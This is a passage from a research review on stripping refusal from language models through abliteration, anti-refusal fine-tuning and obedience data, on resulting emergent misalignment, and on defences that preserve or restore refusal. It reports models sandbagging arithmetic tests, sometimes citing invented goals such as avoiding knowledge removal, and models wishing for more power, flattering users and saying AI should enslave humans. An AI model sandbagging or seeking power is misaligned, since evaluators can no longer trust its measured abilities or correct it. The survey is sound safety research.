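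Another test looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The models were given simple arithmetic problems and told that a high score would interfere with a goal set in the system prompt. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, while the other helpful-only models did so about as often as their counterparts or less. In its written reasoning, the ordinary Opus often identified the setup as a test and rejected it, whereas the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Part of the difference may therefore come from how often each version recognised the test. Underperforming to serve a goal in the system prompt is also a kind of obedience, though people measuring the model's abilities would not want it.

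Models that had lost refusal kept other behaviors that their developers had trained into them. Alibaba trains its Qwen models not to discuss topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The unmodified Qwen3.5 refused 21% of questions on such topics and gave pro-party answers to another 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none but gave pro-party answers to 96.5%. Abliteration had therefore turned refusals into pro-party answers, which a test that counted only refusals would have recorded as an improvement. Jinx did better, refusing 5% and giving pro-party answers to 50%.

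### Anti-refusal training under controlled conditions

The builders of the five models have not published their training methods, so the audit cannot show what caused the problems. Khursheed and colleagues therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They began with supervised training on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. They also included mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

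This anti-refusal training reproduced many of the problems from the audit. The models gave some misaligned answers, generally more as training went on. Haiku often wished for greater capabilities but only occasionally wrote something highly inappropriate unprompted. When questioned about their harmful answers, the models very often expressed regret. They were also sycophantic and responded poorly to prompts that asked them to refuse. The training was entirely in English, but the Qwen models also fulfilled harmful requests in Chinese at high rates.

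As a control, the team replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of benign data. Harmful compliance stayed low and no egregious misalignment appeared, so the harmful content mattered, not just the fine-tuning. The control included only the supervised stage, so it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Its result also seems to conflict with the experiments in which benign data removed refusal from older models. Those experiments used different models and training settings, and the control shows only that benign data is safe under the settings tested.

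Emergent misalignment depended on more than whether the training answers were harmful. The researchers had three models answer the same harmful requests and kept only answers that a judge considered harmful, but training on the three sets led to different amounts of misalignment. In an online discussion of the study, a researcher who had spent a week on similar experiments suggested that style might explain the difference. In those experiments, plain, neutral answers to harmful requests had caused much less misalignment than openly obedient or enthusiastic ones. This evidence is informal and has no published figures, but it deserves a proper test because an affirmative style is also a defining feature of the identity-shifting examples.

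Earlier safety training does not seem to be why anti-refusal training causes emergent misalignment. In experiments, this misalignment was often more common when training started from base models, which had no safety training to overwrite, than when it started from safety-aligned ones. Some base models also often refused harmful requests after instruction tuning on only harmless mathematics, so they must have picked up a tendency to refuse during pretraining.

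### What a written character repaired

Khursheed and colleagues suspected that their anti-refusal training was too shallow because it taught models to comply without giving them a consistent account of why. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act, and used it to train two sets of models. The first set trained on conversations about the constitution as well as the harmful requests and mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, a judge scored these models on how well their answers matched the constitution. The second set had the same training plus a stage of fine-tuning on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

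Both methods reduced emergent misalignment and regret while keeping compliance with harmful requests high. The models also became better at following system prompt instructions to refuse, and the Qwen versions gave fewer slanted answers about China. The models trained on documents very rarely expressed regret when asked how they felt about a harmful answer, and usually denied having feelings or ethical qualms.

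In its reasoning, the version of Haiku without the documents often cited its constitution and stated that no safety deliberation was needed. The version with them almost never mentioned the constitution but acted in line with it. Even this version described itself inconsistently. It sometimes said that it tried to refuse harmful requests because developers' instructions required it to. When asked which kind of training it had received, it often described itself as an ordinary harmless assistant.

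Dubiński's work on conditional misalignment raises the possibility that the character training had only hidden the bad behaviour. To check, Khursheed and colleagues had the models answer harmful requests before asking them questions about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents, but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models. They also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently. However, all the character-trained models showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first.

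The models still often agreed with users' delusions, even though the training included material meant to prevent it. The synthetic documents also made sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) significantly more common than in either ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. These models wrote in their reasoning that doing the arithmetic well would hinder their assigned goal. They occasionally underperformed even without an assigned goal, citing an invented one such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of knowledge. In tests of dangerous ability, this is arguably worse than refusal, because an evaluator can see a refusal but may mistake a deliberately poor answer for a lack of ability.

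Helpful-only training also made models less warm. The team wrote messages in which a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, but many helpful-only models went straight to the question. A system prompt emphasising compassion partly restored the sympathy. The loss suggests that safety training and warmth are linked in these models, perhaps because developers teach both in the same conversations.

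The researchers also used probes for emotional states to look for signs of distress inside the Qwen3 models. Harmful answers activated the probes for guilt and desperation more strongly than benign answers, but calm and other positive states still scored higher. The researchers conclude that the calm tone of the answers probably does not hide strong negative emotions. This is weak evidence either way, because probes can respond to the wording of a text as well as its meaning.

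### Emergent misalignment without lost refusal

The misaligned answers in Khursheed's study are surprising in light of the experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that AI should enslave humans.

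Losing refusal and becoming broadly misaligned seem to be separate effects. Betley's team tested whether models trained on insecure code became misaligned simply because the training had removed their safeguards, by comparing them with models the team called jailbroken. According to an online analysis, *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 2% of the jailbroken models' training examples showed compliance with a harmful request and the other 98% were benign. The models trained on insecure code behaved worse overall than the jailbroken ones but were more likely to refuse harmful requests.

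Later measurements support the separation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, but its refusal rate fell by only 6 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.217, and its refusal rate rose by 4 points.

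Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) blur this distinction in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, where they use "emergent misalignment" for the loss of refusals on topics the training did not target. They collected a model's own refusals on one topic and trained it to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. When they did this for general safety requests, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 37% on that topic, from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity, and from 97% to 40% on questions about bias.

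The loss of refusals spread less widely when they targeted cybersecurity. Mistral's refusals on that topic fell from 67% to 6% and its refusals of safety requests from 94% to 64%, while those on bias barely changed. These results show how widely refusal can disappear after narrow training. The team measured only refusals, general knowledge and false refusals, so the results don't show whether the models would have misbehaved when asked harmless questions.

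### How both results can hold

Betley's jailbroken models and Khursheed's helpful-only models both learned to comply with harmful requests, but only Khursheed's showed noticeable misalignment. The most important difference is probably the amount of harmful data. It made up 2% of the jailbroken models' training set, whereas Khursheed's models had a full course of supervised and reinforcement training on harmful requests.

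Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4o that dilution can hide misalignment from standard tests, and their results for GPT-4.1 were similar. Even when insecure code made up 90% of its training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers no more than about 2% of the time under ordinary prompts, but 43% of the time when the system prompt resembled the code data. A model trained on data with only 2% insecure code would therefore probably have passed Betley's tests as well. Betley's control shows that refusal can disappear with too little harmful data to cause visible misalignment. It does not show that compliance data is harmless in larger amounts. Testing that would require training on equal shares of compliance data and insecure code.

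What the data implies about the assistant may matter too. On the persona account, fulfilling a harmful request suggests an assistant without limits, because the model does what its user asked, while slipping security flaws into a program suggests a malicious one, because the model works against a user who trusts it. Another control by Betley's team supports this. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so that the user had asked for the flaws, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. However, Dubiński's team later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the course version gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. A legitimate purpose in the data therefore seems to limit the problem without removing it.

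*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. Training against refusal normally covers many kinds of harm, whereas insecure code covers only one. The variety in compliance data might therefore also contribute to broad misalignment, even though the data is less malicious than insecure code.

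The results for a helpful-only version of GPT-4o fall between the two. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built it by filtering refusals out of the post-training data and then rewarding the model for answering every request. On 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their lives. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

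The helpful-only model's training had included requests for cruel insults and for instructions on self-harm, so it seems to have learned to produce such content even when not asked. Wang and colleagues distinguish this serious but narrow failure from the broad misalignment of models trained on bad advice. Fine-tuning the helpful-only model on benign data written by humans sometimes tripled the rate of misaligned answers, mostly in the same few areas. Fine-tuning it on deliberately incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, at about the same level as the same fine-tuning did in the safety-aligned GPT-4o.

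However, when OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-aligned one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers. The same mechanism could have amplified any early misbehaviour in Khursheed's models, although those models were rewarded for compliance, not for bad advice.

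Differences in measurement also make the studies look further apart than they are. OpenAI's definition of misalignment covers malicious, illegal and unethical answers but excludes a mere wish for more power. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 mostly expressed wishes for fewer restrictions, many of which would not have counted. The choice of model matters at least as much. On the same 13 datasets, the average shift in bad behaviour that Domingues and colleagues measured ranged from 0.565 for Ministral to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. (The method they used to fine-tune the Qwen model may have reached too little of its unusual architecture.)

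Betley's eight questions, which Khursheed's team also used, measure some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. In Domingues's data, scores on these questions explained 79% of the variation in hostility towards humans, but only 43% of the variation in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Sycophancy was the problem that character training failed to fix in the helpful-only models, and Betley's jailbroken models could also have been sycophantic without showing it on these questions.

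### Different decisions after abliteration

Abliteration removes refusal without any training data, so it can show whether the side effects require harmful examples. People who publish abliterated models often advertise that the method removes only refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this claim by asking models to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the following week, a task that no model refuses.

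The experiment compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model. Each version made five predictions for each of 60 Warsaw-listed companies in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions. Both versions of a model received identical briefings, and both had to state their confidence and write a sentence criticizing each decision. Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between versions would reflect a change in inclination rather than skill.

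| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

Both abliterated models were more optimistic, whether the market rose or fell that week, but neither was better at predicting prices. The finding about optimism is the most reliable because Fafuła had registered that prediction in advance. Another registered prediction, about low confidence, failed. The counts of uncertain words are exploratory because Fafuła settled the word list after the run.

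The original models never refused the task, so abliteration could not have released opinions that refusal had suppressed. Confidence also changed in opposite directions across the models, which is evidence against a general loss of inhibition, although Gemma's change is tiny. A simpler possibility is that the refusal direction overlaps with directions for caution or agreement, so removing it also disturbs them.

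But the study compared only original and abliterated models. It did not include a version edited along an unrelated direction, so it cannot show whether removing refusal caused the optimism or any edit of similar size would have. All the abliterated models came from one publisher, and the task used one role in one language. The results show that abliteration can change more than refusal, but not that abliterated models are more optimistic in general.

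Small technical differences nearly produced false findings. In an early run, an outdated template supplied with the abliterated Gemma garbled its system prompt, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it. An earlier pilot had seemed to show that abliteration removed doubt, but the two versions had been compressed with different software, and the clean experiment did not support the pilot's main finding. The same risk applies to any comparison that uses models modified by hobbyists, including audits of helpful-only models.

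### Emergent alignment

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether narrow training on good behaviour could make a model broadly better, just as narrow training on bad behaviour can make it broadly worse. They first fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on Alpaca to produce a helpful-only model, which followed instructions but had no dedicated safety training. They then trained copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples.

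To create the safety examples, the team had the helpful-only model answer harmful requests. Another model criticised and rewrote each answer according to one of four constitutions. Three expressed major ethical theories, based on consequences, moral rules and virtues respectively. The fourth described a subordinate agent that accepts the role humans give it, obeys them and serves their good.

The team trained some copies on safety examples covering many kinds of harm, and others on examples covering only harassment or only illegal acts. It removed examples from the narrow sets if they also touched on a category reserved for testing. All the narrow copies still did significantly better than the helpful-only model on a general safety benchmark, including on the reserved categories. The models also tended to endorse statements that matched their constitution. The copy trained on consequentialist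 answers about one kind of harm, for instance, endorsed consequentialist statements more than rule-based ones.

The constitutions differed in how well their effects generalized. The ones that produced the safest models after broad training did not always do so after narrow training, so a developer could choose a constitution that works well on familiar requests but less well on new ones.

A simpler reading is that the models learned to refuse. The rewritten answers typically declined the harmful request, and An and colleagues found that a few hundred refusals can teach a base model to decline many kinds of harm. The models' endorsements of ethical statements suggest that they learned something more, but a model can agree with a statement without acting on it. The starting model had also never received anti-refusal training, so the experiment cannot show that a few hundred examples would have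 the same effect on a model like Jinx.

With the subordinate constitution, a model trained to defer to humans became safer because its training data showed it declining harmful requests in that role. Training a model for an obedient role therefore does not necessarily remove refusal. The identity-shifting examples also describe an obedient assistant, but they contain no refusals.

### Obedience and broken refusal

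Khursheed and colleagues distinguish a model that purely follows instructions from one whose refusal mechanisms are broken. Both fulfil harmful requests, so researchers can't tell them apart by attack success rate, but they can with other tests.

| Test | A model that obeys | A model whose refusal is broken |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt tells it to refuse harmful requests | Refuses them | Still fulfils them |
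| A harmful request is unlike those in its training | Fulfils it | May refuse |
| A user questions a harmful answer | Gives a consistent account of why it complied | May disavow the answer |
| A user expresses a delusion without asking for agreement | Can still correct the user | May agree |

Most of the helpful-only models in the audit appear to fail at least two of these tests, so their behavior is too inconsistent to call obedient. Jinx agreed with delusions and disavowed its own answers, while Sonnet 4.5 disavowed its answers and still refused some requests.

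Steerability is the most direct of the tests, but a model that fulfils a forbidden request isn't necessarily ignoring instructions. When a system prompt forbids something that the user then requests, the two instructions conflict, and a model that always gives priority to the latest one would fulfil the request. To rule this out, researchers could have the user ask for refusals at the start of the conversation and make the harmful requests later, or state explicitly which instruction takes priority.

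The method of removing refusal seems to affect how well a safety prompt works afterward. Kabir and Tiganj's safety prompt worked much better after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Khursheed's models had both kinds of training and responded poorly to such prompts. The supervised stage might have caused that poor response, although the prompts and models differed too.

Models fine-tuned on the ten identity-shifting examples don't fit either description neatly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still refused most harmful requests under an ordinary system prompt, so its refusal mechanism was largely intact, whereas the mechanism in Leong's obedient Llama 2 looks more broken. The same kind of obedience data may produce either result, depending on the model and the training.

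The character-trained models came closest to real obedience, since they fulfilled harmful requests by default and refused more often when told to. Training them to comply was not enough to make them refuse on instruction. Khursheed and colleagues also had to specify in the constitution that the model should follow prompts asking it to be harmless, just as they had to specify objective answers about China. A developer who wants an obedient model therefore has to teach it to refuse on instruction as well as to comply.

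## Keeping and restoring refusal

Several teams have tried to preserve refusal during fine-tuning or restore it afterwards. Their results are useful to anyone who sells fine-tuning or releases weights, and also give evidence of how obedience training changes a model. If a small repair brings refusal back, the training probably left intact much of what refusal depends on. Most repairs help only when the person who controls the weights wants them to work.

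### Ten refusals after ten obedience examples

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the ten identity-shifting examples for ten updates. The model's safety score, the share of AdvBench requests it refused, fell from 100% to almost 0%. They then collected the original model's refusals to ten harmful requests from another source and fine-tuned the obedient model on them with the same settings. The score rose to about 99%.

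The ten examples may have reconnected a refusal mechanism that obedience training left intact, or taught the model a new one after obedience training erased the original. Or the recovered model may have refused almost everything. One of the ten requests asked how to evict a tenant *legally*, and the original model misread it and refused. The obedient model was then trained on these ten refusals for ten passes, with no ordinary answers among them. The team reports only how the recovered model responded to harmful requests, so the model may have refused many harmless ones too.

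The recovered model did not quite return to its original state. In the five published examples, the original model always declined to fulfil a "request", but the recovered model twice declined to fulfil an "instruction", a word that recurs in the identity-shifting examples. The model seems to have learned the new refusals without unlearning the obedience data.

An and colleagues needed 100 to 500 refusals to teach base models to refuse, which suggests that the obedient model relearned refusal faster than a base model would learn it. But they mixed their refusals with 1,000 ordinary answers, while Zheng's team trained on refusals alone, which should take fewer examples. A fairer comparison would use the same ten refusals to train a model that had never learned to refuse, then test both models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

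Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that a model can keep an ability it appears to have lost. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. The model's score at judging the tone of statements about monetary policy fell to 0% after training on science questions, then rose to 62% after training on arithmetic. It could not have learned about monetary policy from arithmetic problems, so it must have kept the ability. This experiment did not test refusal, but if a model regained refusal after training on unrelated data, that would be equally strong evidence that it had kept the ability to refuse.

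### What survives harmful training

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, looked for what remains after training on explicit-compliance data. They fine-tuned six models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples. Training on 100 examples reduced the models' refusal rates on AdvBench requests from at least 91% to at most 6%.

Probes trained on the original models could still separate harmful from harmless requests in the fine-tuned ones, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.995. To check that the probes were not just detecting wording, the team took both kinds of request from the same dataset and compared the probes with a classifier that only counted words. The classifier's AUC was about 0.84, and the probes had a higher AUC in 67 of 72 measurements.

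However, new probes also worked on three base models without safety training, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the safety-aligned versions. Models evidently learn most of this distinction in pretraining, so a successful probe on an obedient model is weak evidence that any safety training has survived.

It would also be hard to turn these probes into a monitor. Fine-tuning shifted the scores of both harmful and harmless requests, so the original cut-off between them was at most 60% accurate (guessing would score 50%) in 49 of the 72 measurements. Resetting the cut-off with harmless requests raised average accuracy on new requests to Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to only 71%.

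Lee and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned models could still refuse if they received the right internal signals. They copied one layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying layer 12 restored almost no refusals, while copying layer 15 restored refusal of 77% to 91% of requests. The change was similarly sharp in the other models and came between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through their layers. Copying activations from a harmless request did not restore refusal.

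Fine-tuning had changed the later layers, but they could still produce a refusal when the earlier layers supplied the original activations. This supports the suspicion that Guo and colleagues' early patches had little effect because each changed only one position in the text, although the two teams used different training data.

Refusal therefore seems to take little training to relearn because the model still has much of what refusal requires. It can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, mostly because of pretraining, and its later layers can still turn the right signal into a refusal. It has lost at least part of the processing that produces that signal. Lee's team used only harmful data, so this explanation of Zheng's result is likely but not proven.

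### Freezing the layers that restore refusal

If the original activations at layer 15 can restore refusal, protecting the layers up to about that depth might preserve it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers, keeping their weights fixed while the others trained. After training on five harmful examples, the model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. Freezing the last 18 layers instead left a refusal rate of only 16% to 24%, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

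This protection held with ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. With 100, refusal was close to zero in all six models. The frozen models' answers were still somewhat less harmful, which phrase matching alone would have missed. The share that a safety classifier rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning.

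A business is more likely to have a few harmful examples scattered through useful data. After training on 100 examples, five of them harmful, the partly frozen Llama model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its task. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%.

These shares amount to 5 and 15 harmful examples, so it is unclear whether the share or the number matters more. A company with 10,000 examples would have 500 harmful ones at the same 5% share, and freezing might not protect its model as well.

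Freezing is thus a reasonable precaution against accidental loss of refusal, but it does not stop someone who deliberately chooses data to remove it. The results also show that a provider cannot necessarily protect refusal in the same part of the model where researchers can restore it. Freezing offers no protection once someone else controls the weights, because that person decides which layers to train.

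### Refusal examples and penalties for drift

Adding refusals to the training data is the oldest of these methods. Bianchi and colleagues used safety examples with answers written by GPT-3.5 to give new models some safety, not to protect models that were already aligned, but the examples were soon tested as a defence. In the 2023 mixing tests, the examples reduced the harm from obedience data but did not eliminate it. Later work found that refusals protect better when they match the style of the other training data.

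More recent work suggests that a small amount of good data can help more as a reference point than as extra training examples. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using such data in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Mixing these answers into the training data slightly worsened the model's behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

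A KL penalty gave a better balance. It adds to the training loss a measure of how far the model's predictions on the good examples have drifted from the original model's. One possible reason it worked better is that a model can memorise 300 supplied answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The penalty compares the two models' predictions for every possible next token, so each example provides more information about the original model.

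The penalty did not remove the trade-off, and the choice of good data still mattered. In a second experiment, the team trained a small Gemma model on mathematics in a way that also made it agree with users' mistakes. Examples of good behaviour protected the model mostly on closely related subjects. The experiments measured emergent misalignment and sycophancy, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal.

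Tian and colleagues apply both ideas to refusal in SafeHold, a method for code models that they published in November 2026. Before any customer's training begins, the provider chooses eight harmful requests *u*<sub>i</sub> and writes one standard refusal *y*, which is *K* tokens long. Every update then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) - \frac{\lambda_c}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_k \mid u_i, y_{<k})$$

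The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The second penalises drift at the start of the answer. Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the current model's prediction for the first token and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the original model's. The third trains the model to produce the whole refusal, token by token. The constants λ and λ<sub>c</sub> weight the two safety terms.

The team fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. They counted an answer as a successful attack if a judge rated its harmfulness at least 3 out of 5.

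| Training | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 95.1% |
| First-token penalty only | 71.9% |
| First-token penalty and first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal only | 43.3% |
| SafeHold (first-token penalty and whole refusal) | 23.1% |

Training on the whole refusal was much more effective here than protecting only the first token, although constraints on the first words had preserved most refusals in earlier tests on Llama 2 and Gemma. This result agrees with the team's earlier finding that models can begin a refusal and still give harmful content.

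SafeHold made the models refuse more than they originally did. The original models fulfilled about half of the requests, and the defended ones fulfilled fewer than a quarter. Training on eight requests and one refusal, repeated for 600 updates, must therefore have taught the models to decline requests they used to fulfil. This is further evidence that refusal takes little training to learn. It also means that a successful defence does not show that the original refusal mechanism survived.

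The results depend heavily on the settings. For one model, DeepSeek-Coder, halving the weight on the refusal term raised the attack success rate from 35% to 70%, and doubling the weight raised the rate to 59%. A provider would have to find good settings for each model.

The figures for false refusals are also puzzling. SafeHold's models refused only 2.7% of a set of harmless requests, slightly fewer than the original models did. But the undefended models reportedly refused 59% of them while fulfilling 95% of harmful requests. In Lee's experiments, models that had lost refusal refused none of the harmless requests in a similar test. The 59% may be due to something other than ordinary caution, so the comparison with undefended models probably overstates SafeHold's advantage.

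SafeHold suits a fine-tuning service in which customers upload data and the provider controls the training. It can work even when all of a customer's data is harmful, because it does not need to identify the harmful examples. But it does not protect a model whose weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes that model can leave out the safety terms. Refusal examples and KL penalties have the same limitation.

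### Writing refusal back into the weights

Some methods repair a fine-tuned model without retraining it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called SPECTRA, which does roughly the reverse of abliteration. It takes the refusal direction *r* from the original model and strengthens it in the fine-tuned model's weights.

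Strengthening it everywhere could make the model refuse harmless requests. The team therefore run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model and find the directions in which a chosen layer's output is strongest. With Π as the projection onto those directions, they change the layer's weights *W* to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

If the layer used to output *h*, it now outputs *h* + α(*r*<sup>⊤</sup>Π*h*)*r*. The size of the push towards refusal depends on how much of the output lies in the directions that harmful requests activate. Harmless requests may activate those directions too. In tests on one model, the push differed greatly between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt, but hardly at all a few tokens earlier.

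The team tested five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair for plain harmful requests, harmful requests in the model's field, and one automated jailbreak method.

| Model | Plain requests | Requests in its field | Automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 29% → 12% | 31% → 6% |
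| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17% → 7% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8% → 7% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20% → 5% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 72% → 7% | 66% → 1% |

Four of the five models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests before the repair, so SPECTRA mostly strengthened refusal that was weak in places. It barely affected the models' knowledge of their fields. On 1,000 Alpaca instructions, the rate of false refusals rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points, while the average increases for five other methods ranged from 7.5 to 94 points. But this is an easy test because Alpaca instructions rarely sound dangerous, and harmless questions with alarming words would be more informative.

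Chhabra and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had weakened the medical Llama model's signal along the refusal direction by about a quarter at the layer they repaired. Almost none of the drop came from changes to that layer's own weights, so the earlier layers must have been passing on a weaker signal. Lee's patching results support this conclusion.

It is unclear whether SPECTRA could repair an obedient model. Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back to Llama-3.1-8B's activations after training on harmful data, but this restored little refusal. Kabir and Tiganj had similar trouble with models given supervised training on explicit-compliance data. Training on identity-shifting examples may be easier to counteract, because Leong and colleagues' obedient Llama still produced much of the push towards refusal before a stronger push towards compliance overrode it. Nobody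 seems to have tried SPECTRA on such a model.

Lee and colleagues also tested removing the two largest components of the weight change from fine-tuning. This repair restored refusal of 76% to 100% of harmful requests in four models. But on Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary change in training cut the recovery from 99% of the original refusal rate to 35%, and a deliberate attempt to evade the repair defeated it completely. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work on a model with an unknown history.

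Repairs like these suit a company that has fine-tuned its own model, or downloaded someone else's, and wants the refusals back. The company needs the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, but not the training data. If someone else controls the weights, that person has to agree to the repair and can undo it later.

### A character that is harder to displace

If fine-tuning makes a model obedient by changing the character it plays, a more firmly established character might resist the change. *Context Awareness* tested this with models that had already undergone character training. In that training, the models first learned to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character, then trained on their own reflections about that character.

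The experiment used 11 characters, including a good one, a humorous one, a sarcastic one and a misaligned one. After character training, each model was fine-tuned on harmful data and then answered general questions. Qwen 2.5 7B without character training gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. All 11 characters lowered this rate. The humorous one lowered it to 4.4%, and even the misaligned one lowered it to 6.0%.

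The misaligned character helped, which casts doubt on the explanation and suggests that the character's content mattered less than the additional training. Perhaps any further training on varied conversations would have had the same effect. A control group given the same amount of ordinary training would help settle this. *Context Awareness* also describes the harmful data inconsistently, as insecure code in one place and as four separate datasets in another.

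Results for Llama 3.1 8B varied much more. The good and loving characters each gave no severely misaligned answers out of 1,200, but 17.2% of the sarcastic character's answers were severely misaligned. On Qwen, the sarcastic character was safer than no character training. A developer would therefore need to test a character on each model before relying on it.

The team also wrote new descriptions that taught models to treat training examples as evidence about a task rather than as instructions about who to be. The best one also included traits of good character and lowered Qwen's rate to 3.8%. That figure is based on only about 240 answers, so it is not clearly better than the humorous character's 4.4%. A version without the good traits had a rate of 7.9%, slightly worse than the rate with no character training.

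Unlike defences that work during fine-tuning, character training is completed before release, and its effects remain in the weights that others receive. It might therefore protect a model from a customer's careless fine-tuning even when the developer isn't involved. But these experiments measured emergent misalignment and did not test refusal or fine-tuning on obedience data. They also used only light fine-tuning, and someone who wanted an obedient model could keep training until the character was lost.

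### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The harm a model can do without refusal is limited by its knowledge and skills. Developers can therefore try to remove dangerous material from the training data, which reduces the harm if fine-tuning for obedience removes refusal but does not protect refusal itself.

How much filtering achieves probably depends on the ability. Hacking draws heavily on programming and knowledge of how computer systems work, which a useful coding model also needs. Filtering may work better for dangerous abilities that depend on rarer, more specialised facts. It also takes knowledge away from people with legitimate uses for it, such as security teams testing their own systems.

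Filtering could even make refusal harder to teach. Lee's base models learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in pretraining, and refusal training seems to build on that distinction. A model that had read nothing about a kind of attack might be worse at recognising a request for help with it. Developers would need to test for this, perhaps with a filter that keeps text describing a danger and removes only the practical details.

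Of these approaches, removing knowledge is the most likely to help when someone else controls the weights. Fine-tuning on ten obedience examples might make a filtered model willing to help with an attack, but it would not teach the model how. Someone with enough time and suitable data could still train the knowledge back in, but that should take more effort than removing refusal.
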